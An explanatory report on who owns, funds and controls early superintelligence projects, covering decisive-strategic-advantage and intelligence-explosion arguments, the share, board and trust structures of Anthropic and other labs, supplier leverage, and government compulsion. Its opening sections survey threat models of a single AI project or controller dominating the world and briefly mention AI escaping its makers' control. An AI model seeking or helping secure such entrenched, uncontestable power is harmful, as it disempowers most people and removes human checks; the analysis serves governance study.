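# Who would own and fund early superintelligence, and how far the advantage would be concentrated

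## What concentrated advantage means and how to judge it

Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, including science, engineering, strategy, persuasion and management. This definition follows Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Whoever first built or controlled such AI could run many copies of it at once. They might gain wealth, political power and military strength that nobody else could match, and might then be able to keep them. People disagree about how likely that is, largely because they disagree about who would hold the AI, how far ahead they would be, and what could still stop them.

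### The basic terms

Transformative AI is a lower bar than superintelligence. It means AI capable enough to profoundly change the economy, the labour market and national security if fully deployed. Software that did ordinary office work passably at a hundredth of a clerk's wage might qualify, even if it were no smarter than a good engineer. So a company could hold a great deal of power well before anyone built superintelligence.

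An intelligence explosion is a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research, and the better AI that results speeds it up further. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky traces the idea to a 1965 paper by the mathematician I. J. Good. A machine shop that uses its lathes to make better lathes is in a similar but slow loop, because people still have to design each new lathe.

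A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate all rivals, whether or not it chooses to. One historical comparison is the United States just after 1945, when no other country had the atomic bomb. Readers of Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a chapter summary for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, argued over whether the comparison works. One thought the Americans could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities early. Another pointed out that the Soviet Union had lost much of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942, and had recovered. Grace commented that even if the country could have dominated the world, a small group within it would have found that hard.

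Entrenchment means turning a temporary lead into a position that rivals, voters or courts can no longer reverse. For example, a club chairman who has won one election would entrench that lead by rewriting the rules so that only the chairman can call elections.

### Kinds of advantage, and kinds of hold on a project

An economic advantage is a large share of income and assets, gained for instance by selling work that nobody else can do as cheaply. A political advantage is the ability to decide what a government does, bypassing the people who would normally have a say. A geopolitical advantage lets one state impose terms on others, by force or because they depend on it. Each can help produce the others, but it is possible to have one without the others. A company can earn enormous profits and still lose in court, and a state could dominate its neighbours while its citizens continued to vote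 governments out.

Different parties can also own, fund and control an AI project. An owner holds economic rights, meaning a shareholder's claim on profits and sale value, but may have no votes. A funder pays for the work, above all for compute (the chips and data centres that train and run AI). A holder of control rights can choose directors, set policy or direct what the AI is used for, regardless of who receives the profits.

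In a hypothetical company, pension funds hold 80% of the shares, but those shares carry no votes. A cloud provider pays for the data centres in return for a cut of sales. The founder holds the few voting shares and picks the board. So the pension funds own most of the company, the cloud provider funds it and the founder controls it. If the founder decides to keep the best model in-house, the pension funds can do very little. The cloud provider has slightly more leverage, since it could threaten to switch off the machines.

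Grace summarises a related distinction Bostrom made between the number of people who work on a project and the number who control it. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, according to Rose Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration* for 80,000 Hours, but only a president and a few advisers decided how to use the atomic bomb it built. Grace adds that the people who run an AI project need not be the people who direct the AI. A company might sell adapted versions of its AI to many organisations with different goals. All the copies together could then outperform the rest of humanity without giving anyone a decisive strategic advantage, because they would answer to different parties.

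### Where the concern came from

In late 2008 Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued in a long series of blog posts over whether one AI project could get far ahead of the rest of the world. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the exchange; "foom" was their word for very rapid self-improvement.

Hanson opened with an imaginary firm called UberTool, which finds a set of tools that help improve one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and emerges only when its costs are low enough to enter and dominate most industries. The closest real case Hanson knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team publicly demonstrated the computer mouse for the first time, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s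 and dispersed without ever dominating an industry. Hanson thought this was because tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few big ones, and the small ones build up across a large community of makers and users.

Yudkowsky thought AI would be different because it could improve itself. *What I Think, If Not Why*, his December 2008 list of positions, held that past a certain point this self-improvement would become strong and sustainable, and the AI would quickly approach the limits of its hardware. His argument would hold even if this took two years rather than a week, because a processor running at two billion steps a second completes about 10^17 steps in two years. Hanson replied that if the AI became visible after one year, the world would have another year to destroy it. Yudkowsky answered that keeping a project secure for two years is difficult but hardly unheard-of.

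Hanson also objected that an AI would have to grow by some twenty orders of magnitude to go from unimportant to stronger than the world, far more than growth economists or most AI researchers would estimate. Yudkowsky rejected that reading. He expected some years of work to reach a critical point, then a gain of two to six orders of magnitude before the AI had advanced nanotechnology, and further gains after that.

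Hanson and Yudkowsky were closer to agreeing on what would settle the matter. Hanson listed conditions that widen the gap between the best competitor and the rest: unequal resources, earlier wins that make later wins easier, and designs in which a few crucial choices matter more than many small ones. Other conditions narrow it, such as leaks of information, shared standards, antitrust law, and firms that need one another's inputs or own shares in one another. Yudkowsky accepted all of these and added "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work, which is more or less the crux of their disagreement. Engelbart's failure is weaker evidence than it looks if AI can also supply the thousands of small insights. Yudkowsky's own precedents, the origin of life and the rise of the human brain, are weak for a different reason, since neither involved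 rivals who could buy, copy or steal the winning design.

Bostrom's 2014 book tied this worry to the speed of takeoff. In Grace's account of the argument, a project gains a decisive strategic advantage if the gap between it and the next project is big enough, and a faster takeoff widens the gap. Leaders in past technology races were typically a few months to a few years ahead. Suppose an AI project leads by six months. If the climb from human level to superintelligence takes ten years, the runner-up reaches much the same abilities shortly after the leader. If it takes three months, the leader finishes before the runner-up starts. Bostrom thought the climb was more likely to take somewhere between minutes and years than to take decades. A leader with a decisive advantage might then form what he called a singleton, a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top.

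Paul Christiano, an AI researcher who contributed a dissent to Grace's summary, doubted that the lead would be large enough. New technologies usually spread, because selling or leasing them pays better than hoarding them, and a small group that hoards will still do research more slowly than everyone else combined. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the world, which Christiano called conceivable but unlikely. The figure depends heavily on the budget, though. A team with $100 billion would need only a hundredfold jump to reach the same size, so the objection loses force as projects grow. (Later models of the lead do this more carefully.)

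Gradual progress does not guarantee an even spread either. AI Impacts' *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* makes this case against the common view that AI will resemble the Industrial Revolution, with many projects close behind the leader and coalitions to hold it back. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a milder picture in which ordinary political and economic competition decides most of the outcome, but it makes an exception for the American and Chinese governments and perhaps the biggest corporations, so the "many projects" could turn out to be only five.

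Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who later founded SingularityNET, a decentralised marketplace for AI services, concluded that many contributors should develop advanced AI in the open, so that no one company or government owns it. His proposal could work even if Hanson is wrong about speed, but only if openness divides control. That is not obvious, because whoever has the most chips can also make the most of published code.

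### Why obedient AI does not remove the problem

Ownership of a superintelligence hardly matters unless the AI does what its controllers want, so questions about ownership need that as a working assumption. Much of the writing about superintelligence instead concerns AI that escapes its makers' control.

Obedient AI may even make it easier to concentrate power. Stead and Hobbs, in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, point out that heads of state have always needed generals, intelligence services and senior officials, any of whom could refuse an order or stage a coup. Company heads have needed boards and executives. Ordinary people have had bargaining power too, because rulers needed their labour and military service. Loyal AI systems could replace much of this cooperation. Hadshar's profile adds that people who want to seize power may hesitate to use AI that might turn on them,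 and that reliable AI removes this reason to hesitate.

Good intentions alone do not make a concentrated advantage acceptable. In 2008 Yudkowsky wanted a powerful AI to draw its values from the whole human species rather than from its programmers. Hanson replied that many people would still regard an attempt to build such an AI as an act of war against them. For similar reasons, Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends not only technical work on the AI itself but also distributing data centres and chip supply across democratic countries, keeping frontier AI available to many parties, and making sure that the politicians and chief executives in charge are competent and accountable.

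### When concentration becomes extreme

Stead and Hobbs define power as the ability to secure the outcomes one favours, including over the resistance of others. Their definition of extreme AI-driven power concentration has three parts, and all of them have to hold:

- AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire the power, whether economic, political, military or over what people know and believe.
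- The actor uses it to severely disempower a majority of people.
- The result becomes structurally entrenched, so that nobody can meaningfully contest or reverse it.

This works fairly well as a test because we can identify where a case fails. An AI company with vast profits that a regulator can still break up meets only the first condition. A government that uses AI to spy on its opponents, but then loses an election and leaves, fails on entrenchment. Even a successful coup in one country would fall short if the majority in question is a majority of humanity, since no country contains one. 80,000 Hours similarly argues that no single institution makes all the important decisions today, so seizing one would be only a step towards extreme concentration.

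The hard part is telling when power can no longer be contested. Hadshar's notes, *Sense-making about extreme power concentration*, help by sorting the existing limits on power into three kinds. Formal checks include law and elections. Checks on hard power exist because several parties have capital, soldiers and the means to earn money. Soft checks include access to information and the fact that truth is often more convincing than lies. Losing one kind makes the others easier to lose. Hadshar also separates power that somebody deliberately seeks from power that builds up without anyone planning it, which a search for plotters would miss. This unplanned kind can arise, for example, when competition pushes companies to release persuasive AI before people have defences against it.

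### How power is spread today

World output is still fairly dispersed. 80,000 Hours puts the largest national share at about a quarter and says that no company reaches 1%. Walmart, the largest company by revenue, takes in $680 billion, equal to about 0.6% of the world's $110 trillion output. Even this overstates Walmart's share, because its revenue includes the cost of goods bought from suppliers, which output figures count only once.

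Wealth is much more unequal. According to the World Inequality Lab's 2026 report, the richest tenth of people own three-quarters of it and the poorer half own 2%. The top 0.001%, fewer than 60,000 people, own three times as much as the poorer half. Bloomberg's *World's Rich Own Triple The Wealth Of Poorest Half, Study Finds* (2025) puts average wealth at almost €1 billion in the top group and about €6,500 in the poorer half, a ratio of roughly 150,000 to one. The people in the top group have different interests, though, so they are not a single actor.

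Formal checks on power have been weakening, and AI has contributed little to this. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) counts 92 autocracies and 87 democracies at the end of 2025. The share of the world's population living in autocracies rose from 50% in 2005 to 74% in 2025, while the share in liberal democracies, where courts and legislatures effectively restrain the executive, fell from 17% to 7%. In the United States, home to several of the leading AI companies, the report's measure of legislative constraints on the executive fell by a third in 2025, to its lowest level in over a century.

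Control of the inputs to AI is far more concentrated than the world economy. Stead and Hobbs report that Nvidia's chips made up 83% of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026, that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced semiconductors, and that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of the world's AI compute. If AI becomes the main source of economic and military strength, power could come to be distributed less like economic output and more like these inputs.

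### The order in which to judge a case

Anyone assessing a particular AI project can take five questions in turn:

1. Who holds the project, counting owners, funders and controllers separately, and including any government that can give it orders?
2. How big is its lead, measured against the time its rivals need to catch up?
3. What could the holder do with that lead, in markets, at home and abroad?
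4. Could rivals, voters or courts still undo the result?
5. What would spread the advantage more widely, and would it spread control or only income?

How much each answer matters depends on the others. *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism* (2026) argues that if a single AI came to dominate everything, property rights would survive only as long as it allowed them, so a list of shareholders helps predict the future only if power stays divided among many agents. A huge lead also matters less if the copies answer to many different parties. And a remedy for one kind of hold can leave the others unchanged. The invented company above could double its number of shareholders, and the founder would still pick the board.

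## Finding out who owns, funds and controls an AI company

Working out who holds an AI project means asking separately about profits, votes, directors, supplies and access. Companies that sell shares to the American public have to file most of this information with the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator. Private companies disclose far less, so the evidence about them comes mostly from press releases, agreements with regulators, and the accounts of listed companies that have invested in them.

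### Five questions and where to look

1. Who has a claim on the profits? Start with the table of principal stockholders in the prospectus, the document a company gives investors when it sells shares. After a listing, the annual proxy statement has a newer table.
2. Who has the votes? Read the charter, or the prospectus section headed "Description of Capital Stock". Look for shares with no votes, shares with several votes each, and shares that carry a fixed percentage of the total.
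3. Who picks the board? The charter covers this too, but a trust agreement, stockholders' agreement or voting proxy can change the answer. Companies file these as numbered exhibits.
4. Who supplies the money and the compute? Look for purchase commitments and leases in the notes to the accounts, then for the contracts among the exhibits, then in the suppliers' own filings.
5. Who can use the strongest unreleased models, and who decides whether to release them? No securities form asks for this. Company safety policies and agreements with regulators come closest.

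Readers need to check which version of a document they have. A company first files a registration statement (Form S-1), usually amends it several times, and issues a final prospectus (Form 424B4) only after setting the price. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated 17 November, proposed selling 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, or about $61 billion at the middle of the range. The sale that closed three days later came to $93.5 billion.

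The exhibits are worth reading even though companies black out parts of them. In *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, Rijo (2026) reviewed the 33 attached to Anthropic's first filing. They included the trust and founder agreements, a chip lease, five financing agreements with Amazon, Broadcom and Google, and two irrevocable proxies that let the chief executive vote shares belonging to charities. Anthropic withheld the chip prices and the revenue targets it must meet to receive Google's money, but the exhibits were still a big improvement on what had been public. Less than three weeks earlier, in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a LessWrong forum post, loops (2026) had to guess at the contents of the trust agreement because nobody had published it.

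Some relationships missing from an AI company's own filings appear in its suppliers' filings. In *Adding it Up*, Cape Fear Advisors (2026) compared Anthropic's amended prospectus with its partners' filings for the year and counted eighteen relationships. Only four were named by both sides. Four others appeared only in the partner's filings, including one with the cloud company Akamai, to which Anthropic has committed about $11.6 billion.

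### Anthropic's shares and votes

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. Press reports of the amount raised vary because they count different things. The basic offering was 980 million shares at $83, or about $81.3 billion. The banks running the sale then used their option to buy another 147 million shares, which Anthropic (2026) includes in its closing total of $93.5 billion. Of that total, $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to existing shareholders who sold. Seven chip and cloud companies also bought $26.0 billion of non-voting stock at the same price, in a private sale alongside the public one.

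After Anthropic's IPO, Amazon held 14.6% of the stock and Google held 13.4%, according to the final prospectus as reported by Lichtenberg (2026) in *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today's IPO*. At $83 a share, those stakes were worth about $161 billion and $147 billion. The percentages exclude the banks' extra shares, which would lower each by less than 0.2 percentage points. Amazon also holds notes that can convert into shares. Converting all of them would raise its stake to 23.6%, but they can convert only while its stake is at or below 12%. Amazon chose not to waive that cap for the listing.

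The total number of Anthropic shares is also unclear. If Amazon's 1.94 billion shares are 14.6% of the company, there are about 13.3 billion in all, but the $1.5 trillion valuation reported in newspapers implies about 18 billion. The larger figure presumably includes shares that Anthropic has promised but not yet issued, for example to employees. Percentage stakes in different companies are comparable only if they are based on the same kind of total.

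All the shares Amazon and Google hold are Class N, which have the same claim on profits as the ordinary Class A shares but no vote on general matters. If Amazon sold some of its shares to an unrelated buyer, those shares would convert to Class A and carry one vote each. A third class of shares would still prevent the buyer from outvoting the founders.

Anthropic issued a single Class F share to a company that its seven co-founders own. The share carries 50.1% of the general vote and no claim on profits. The Class A shares together carry the other 49.9%, however many Anthropic issues. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, puts each founder's holding at about 240 million Class A shares, which together come to roughly an eighth of the company. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave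 them with about 2.5% of Anthropic and still a majority of the votes.

If most of the founders cannot agree on how to vote the Class F share, though, its votes split the same way as the public's. The share disappears once the founders' company has included fewer than three of the seven for 90 days.

### Anthropic's board and its trust

Anthropic's board has seven seats. The founders choose three directors through the general vote, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust chooses the other four through a Class T share. The trust has places for five trustees. They hold no equity in the company, and Anthropic (2026) describes them as independent of its management and investors. In the original design, the trust would elect one of five directors at first, then two, then three, as time passed or Anthropic raised more money (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit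 Trust*).

Trustees choose their own successors and serve one-year terms, which can be renewed without limit. At the listing, one of the five seats was empty, and the others were held by Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative; Richard Fontaine, a national security specialist; Ben Bernanke, the former Federal Reserve chairman; and Christopher Stubbs, a physicist.

The trust's majority of four board seats out of seven depends on one seat it doesn't fully control. The board's nominating committee can reject the trust's candidate for that seat and put the matter to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by TechCrunch. The committee can do the same if the trust tries to remove that director without alleging misconduct. Nasdaq normally expects such committees to be independent, but exempts companies that have a controlling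 holder. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president and co-founder Daniela Amodei on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* The founders and the trust can therefore count on three seats each, and employees may decide the seventh.

Mowshowitz concludes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. That seems right for the contested seat, although the founders would have to win a staff vote. The trust had also left one of its four seats empty since May, so in October it had chosen only three of the six sitting directors, and the chief executive broke ties under the charter then in force.

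Accounts also conflict on what the trust can stop. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), the Swiss magazine Bilanz's version of a Wall Street Journal article, says the trust can halt company decisions. But *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that Anthropic's filing gives the trustees no authority over strategy or daily management. The filing should carry more weight. The trust can advise, and it can replace directors, but it can't overrule an executive directly.

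This leaves the fifth question, access to unreleased models, largely unanswered. Executives and staff decide how to build and deploy Claude, under the board's supervision. Before the listing, the charter required Anthropic to warn the trust in advance about certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else. But *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, found no explicit rule in the prospectus giving the board the final say over releasing a powerful but dangerous model. This matters because a company could gain a lot from a model it uses internally and never releases.

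### How suppliers gain leverage without votes

Anthropic has promised to spend at least $121.3 billion with Google between April 2026 and July 2033, and at least $110 billion with Amazon between May 2026 and April 2036, "regardless of actual usage". *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports another $44.9 billion promised to Microsoft. The payments fall due only as each supplier delivers the capacity. *Amazon, Google and Microsoft hold $269bn of Anthropic compute contracts* (Rijo, 2026) gives a slightly lower total for the same three companies because it uses the first filing. It also reports $161.2 billion in leases from the chip company Broadcom.

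Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*, puts Anthropic's total commitments at roughly $900 billion, nearly all for compute and infrastructure. The company's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.3 billion. Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*, calculates that spending on compute and infrastructure equalled 55% of that revenue, down from about 200% of revenue a year earlier.

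Google has the most varied ties to Anthropic. It rents chips to Anthropic, resells Claude to its own cloud customers for a fee, owns 13.4% of the company, finances it, and sells a competing model, Gemini. None of this lets Google vote against Anthropic's management. But if chips ran short, Google could supply Gemini first, and Anthropic warns investors that its cloud providers may put their own needs ahead of Anthropic's.

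The cloud companies also gain leverage over Anthropic by reselling Claude. Between January and September 2026, Anthropic earned about 44% of its revenue from customers who bought Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023, as Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus. Anthropic acknowledges that this lets the cloud companies see its prices and commercial terms. A rival with that information knows roughly what it would take to win the same customers.

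Broadcom rents chips to Anthropic and lets it borrow the rent. Anthropic can pay its quarterly fees with notes instead of cash, up to a total of $42 billion. The notes carry 9% annual interest, or 13% if Anthropic issues them during what the contract calls a Breach Period, and the interest is added to the debt each quarter. A $1 billion note at 9% would grow to about $1.56 billion in five years. Broadcom also bought about $1 billion of Anthropic's stock in November.

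Some of the money depends on conditions that the supplier helped to set. Google can make its financing depend on Anthropic meeting revenue targets, and AMD agreed to buy up to $5 billion of stock as Anthropic received and installed AMD chips. In principle, this lets a supplier steer a customer towards its own hardware. Zinner reasonably cautions that having these rights does not show that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

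The lenders probably have little leverage for now. Mowshowitz counted $131 billion in hand before the listing, and only $70.7 billion of the commitments falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. The private share sale also turned $12.5 billion of conditional financing from Google and AMD into cash. Suppliers also have something to lose if they use their leverage, since Google would damage both its $147 billion shareholding and a very large customer.

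The owners of the data centres have a stronger position, because Anthropic could raise more money within weeks but couldn't build replacement data centres that quickly. Buying from several suppliers makes Anthropic less dependent on each one, though not all of the deals are long-term. According to PitchBook (2026), either side could end SpaceX's agreement to supply Anthropic with compute by giving 90 days' notice, and SpaceX owns xAI, another rival.

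### OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has not listed its shares, so there is no public prospectus. In June 2026 it announced that it had confidentially submitted an S-1 but that a listing "may be a while", as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. The best document for now is a memorandum that OpenAI signed with California's attorney general in October 2025, when it turned its business into a public benefit corporation. A public benefit corporation is a for-profit company whose directors must consider a stated public purpose and the people its conduct affects, as well as shareholders' returns. Anthropic has the same legal form.

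After OpenAI's restructuring, the non-profit OpenAI Foundation owned 26% of the business, Microsoft owned roughly 27%, and staff and other investors owned the remaining 47%, though later share sales may have changed these proportions. The Foundation appoints and removes every director despite its minority stake. OpenAI also agreed to buy a further $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services, so Microsoft is another supplier that owns a large share of its customer.

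OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place, first decides whether a model is safe enough to release. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release even if the model meets the company's thresholds. This rule is clearer than anything in Anthropic's prospectus. Its weakness is that many of the foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The two who do not are Zico Kolter, who chairs the committee, and Paul Christiano, the AI researcher who had doubted that a single project could outgrow the world. Christiano joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and is a non-voting observer on the company's board.

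Google and Meta are simpler cases because all voting shareholders vote together and the founders hold most of the votes. Alphabet, Google's parent, has Class A shares with one vote each, Class B shares with ten, and Class C shares with none. At the end of 2024, Larry Page and Sergey Brin held enough Class B shares to cast just over half the votes. At Meta, Mark Zuckerberg had about 61% of the votes in 2025 with about 13% of the stock. Both companies' annual proxy statements give the current figures.

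Selling new stock reduces the voting power of ten-vote shares, but not of Anthropic's Class F shares. In October 2026 Meta was considering a record $95 billion share sale to pay for AI, according to KSL. That sale would still leave Zuckerberg with a comfortable majority of the votes.

xAI, which makes the Grok models, became part of Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX in February 2026. Anyone who wants a share of xAI's profits now has to buy into rockets and satellites too, and a vote at SpaceX covers all of them at once. SpaceX listed in June, raising $75 billion at a valuation of $1.765 trillion. In 2025, before the merger and the listing, Musk owned about 42% of SpaceX and had about 79% of the votes. Both events will have changed those numbers, so the place to check is SpaceX's own final prospectus of 12 June.

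| | Claim on profits | General votes | Who picks the board | Money and compute | Who decides on releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (November 2026) | Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%, founders roughly an eighth, others the rest | Founders 50.1%, Class A holders 49.9% | Trust four seats, one open to a staff vote; founders three | Share sales; Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Broadcom | Executives under the board; no explicit final say |
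| OpenAI | Foundation 26%, Microsoft about 27% (October 2025), staff and other investors the rest | No prospectus yet | Foundation, all seats | Private investors; Microsoft and other clouds | Chief executive; foundation committee can halt |
| Google (Alphabet) | Mostly public shareholders | Page and Brin just over half (end of 2024) | Page and Brin, if they vote together | Own profits, chips and data centres | Management |
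| Meta | Zuckerberg about 13%, others the rest (2025) | Zuckerberg about 61% (2025) | Zuckerberg | Own profits and data centres; possible share sale | Management |
| xAI (SpaceX) | Musk about 42% (2025, before merger) | Musk about 79% (2025, before merger) | Musk | $75 billion listing; own data centres | Management |

In four of the five companies, between one and seven founders have a majority of the general vote. At OpenAI a non-profit board has the equivalent power. Millions of people own some of these companies through pension and index funds, and that gives them an income without a say. (Proposals for public or worldwide shareholding run into the same difficulty unless the new shares carry real votes.)

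### Sovereign funds

States also own small stakes in these companies through sovereign funds, which invest a government's money for profit. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority were among the investors when Anthropic raised $13 billion in September 2025 (Anthropic, 2025). MGX, an Abu Dhabi state-backed fund, has invested in both OpenAI and xAI.

These stakes are hard to track. Under American rules, investors must disclose a holding once it passes 5% of a class of voting stock. At Anthropic's listing price, 5% of the whole company would be worth more than $50 billion, so a fund could own billions of dollars of stock without appearing in the main ownership table. Large investment managers, including some sovereign funds, also report their American shares each quarter on Form 13F.

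A small shareholder has little formal influence at a company where the founders hold most of the votes. A fund's leverage probably comes earlier, when a private company needs billions for its next data centre and the fund can attach conditions or refuse to invest. Governments have separate, and usually much greater, powers over companies on their own territory.

### The argument over founder control

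Anthropic defends its structure by arguing, in its explanation of the trust, that every important way corporate law holds directors to account pushes them towards stockholders' financial interests. Powerful AI could harm people who own no shares, just as a factory's pollution harms people who never bought its products. Investors would have little reason to slow down a profitable model to protect outsiders. According to the filing, the seven founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission".

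Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, told the Associated Press that Twitter's directors would have breached their duty to shareholders if they had refused Elon Musk's offer, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run the company (ABC News, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, 2026). Musk had offered far more than their advisers thought Twitter was worth. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered things other than the price. At Anthropic, a buyer would also need the founders' votes.

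Some evidence suggests that investors don't suffer much from founder control. Since 1980, technology companies that listed with more than one class of share have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over their first three years, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Lichtenberg cites these figures, which the finance professor Jay Ritter compiled. They don't prove that founder control helps, because the founders best placed to insist on extra votes are those whose companies investors already want. They also don't measure how founder control affects the public.

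One objection is that very few people can do anything if the founders are wrong. Anthropic tells Class A holders that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of votes. The founders helped select the first trustees. Frazier called relying on five people "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Public benefit status adds little protection, because a company has wide leeway to decide whether it is benefiting humanity. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, worries that people in Silicon Valley sincerely believe whatever they are doing is good for humanity.

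A mission-minded board can also be unaccountable. Fortune (2026) compares OpenAI's structure before 2025 with that of Ben & Jerry's, whose independent board could not easily be removed by its parent company, Unilever. After a political dispute in July 2021, seven American states divested nearly $1 billion of pension holdings in Unilever. The company's market value fell by at least $20 billion over the following months, though the boycotts may not explain the whole fall. The law professor Jesse Fried called the arrangement "ill-considered".

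Anthropic's founders and trust are decent protection against investors demanding faster releases, but much weaker protection against the founders themselves. The trust's directors could still remove the chief executive if they voted together, but Mowshowitz thinks the current trustees look more like a good corporate governance body than an AI safety one. In the same review, he reads the filing as making recursive self-improvement, the loop behind an intelligence explosion, the core of the business plan. If that succeeded within a few years, the founders would probably still hold their Class F share.

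Formal power to remove a leader may not be enough to control a company. OpenAI's board fired Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Employees revolted, investors applied pressure, and Altman returned four days later, while most of the directors who had removed him left. An independent review later attributed the firing to a breakdown in trust, not safety concerns. The board had the legal right to choose the chief executive but could not run the company without its staff. A future board might instead face a chief executive who no longer needs the staff to stay because his or her AI does most of their work.

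## Finding out what governments and militaries own, pay for and can command

A government that owns no shares in an AI company can still have more power over it than any shareholder. In June 2026 the US government got Anthropic's two best models taken off the market worldwide for 18 days. Two weeks after the withdrawal began, OpenAI held back its new models because officials had asked it to. In the Lawfare article *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system, in which companies wait for approval before releasing their strongest models although no law requires it.

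A state can hold AI in four ways: it can own the project, fund it, buy from it or compel a company.

| | Usual legal instrument | What the state gets | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own | Ordinary shares, a "golden share" with vetoes, a state company | Profits, plus votes or vetoes if the shares carry them | Investment agreement, company filings |
| Fund | Grants, loans, state investment funds | Whatever conditions it attaches to the money | Award documents, fund registrations |
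| Buy | Procurement contract | Use of the AI on agreed terms | Contract notices, the supplier's usage policy |
| Compel | Export controls, emergency production laws, licensing, intelligence laws | Obedience, with or without payment | Statutes, official letters, court records |

These overlap in practice. A grant can turn into shares, and a government that is unhappy as a customer can fall back on compulsion.

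### Shares and public money in the United States

In August 2025 the US government agreed to take 9.9% of the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. The money was aid it had already promised: $5.7 billion in unpaid grants under the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that subsidises chip factories, and $3.2 billion for making secure military chips. The government got no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's directors on most matters, so it gained a financial stake but almost no control. It also received the right to buy another 5% at $20 a share, but only if Intel's stake in its chip-making business fell below 51%, so this right mostly works as a penalty for selling the factories.

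The government had done the reverse two months earlier, when the Japanese company Nippon Steel bought US Steel. It took a single golden share with no claim on profits, which lets the president veto decisions such as moving the headquarters abroad. Anyone reading about a government stake in an AI company should find out which of these deals it resembles. (Proposals to nationalise AI companies would combine both kinds of right.)

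Public money can also pay for compute that the state owns. In June 2026, President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) directed officials to plan secure government computing facilities for advanced AI, if Congress provides the money. The government would still need frontier models to run in them, which it currently gets from private companies.

### What the Pentagon buys

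In the summer of 2025 the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic's was to run for two years, so the full amount would have come to about $50 million every six months. That is 0.3% of what Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026, so the department's leverage over the company doesn't come from its spending.

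A military buyer can still gain a lot of practical control. Judge Rita Lin described how this worked for Claude in *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). Once the department or a contractor has installed a Claude model, Anthropic can't see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. The version for national security customers records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic can't read the scores. Its limits on military use were therefore contractual promises that it had no technical means of enforcing.

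### The dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. Anthropic received a top-secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. By January 2026, its terms for the defence department allowed the analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, which roughly means using weapons that select and kill people without a human decision.

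In autumn 2025 the department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. In January Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal decisions, and that AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law had never addressed. He offered to help the department move to another supplier.

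Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. According to the district court in California, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. Otherwise he would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label Congress created with saboteurs and foreign spies in mind, or he might invoke the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private production for national defence. The two threats are hard to reconcile, since the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is indispensable.

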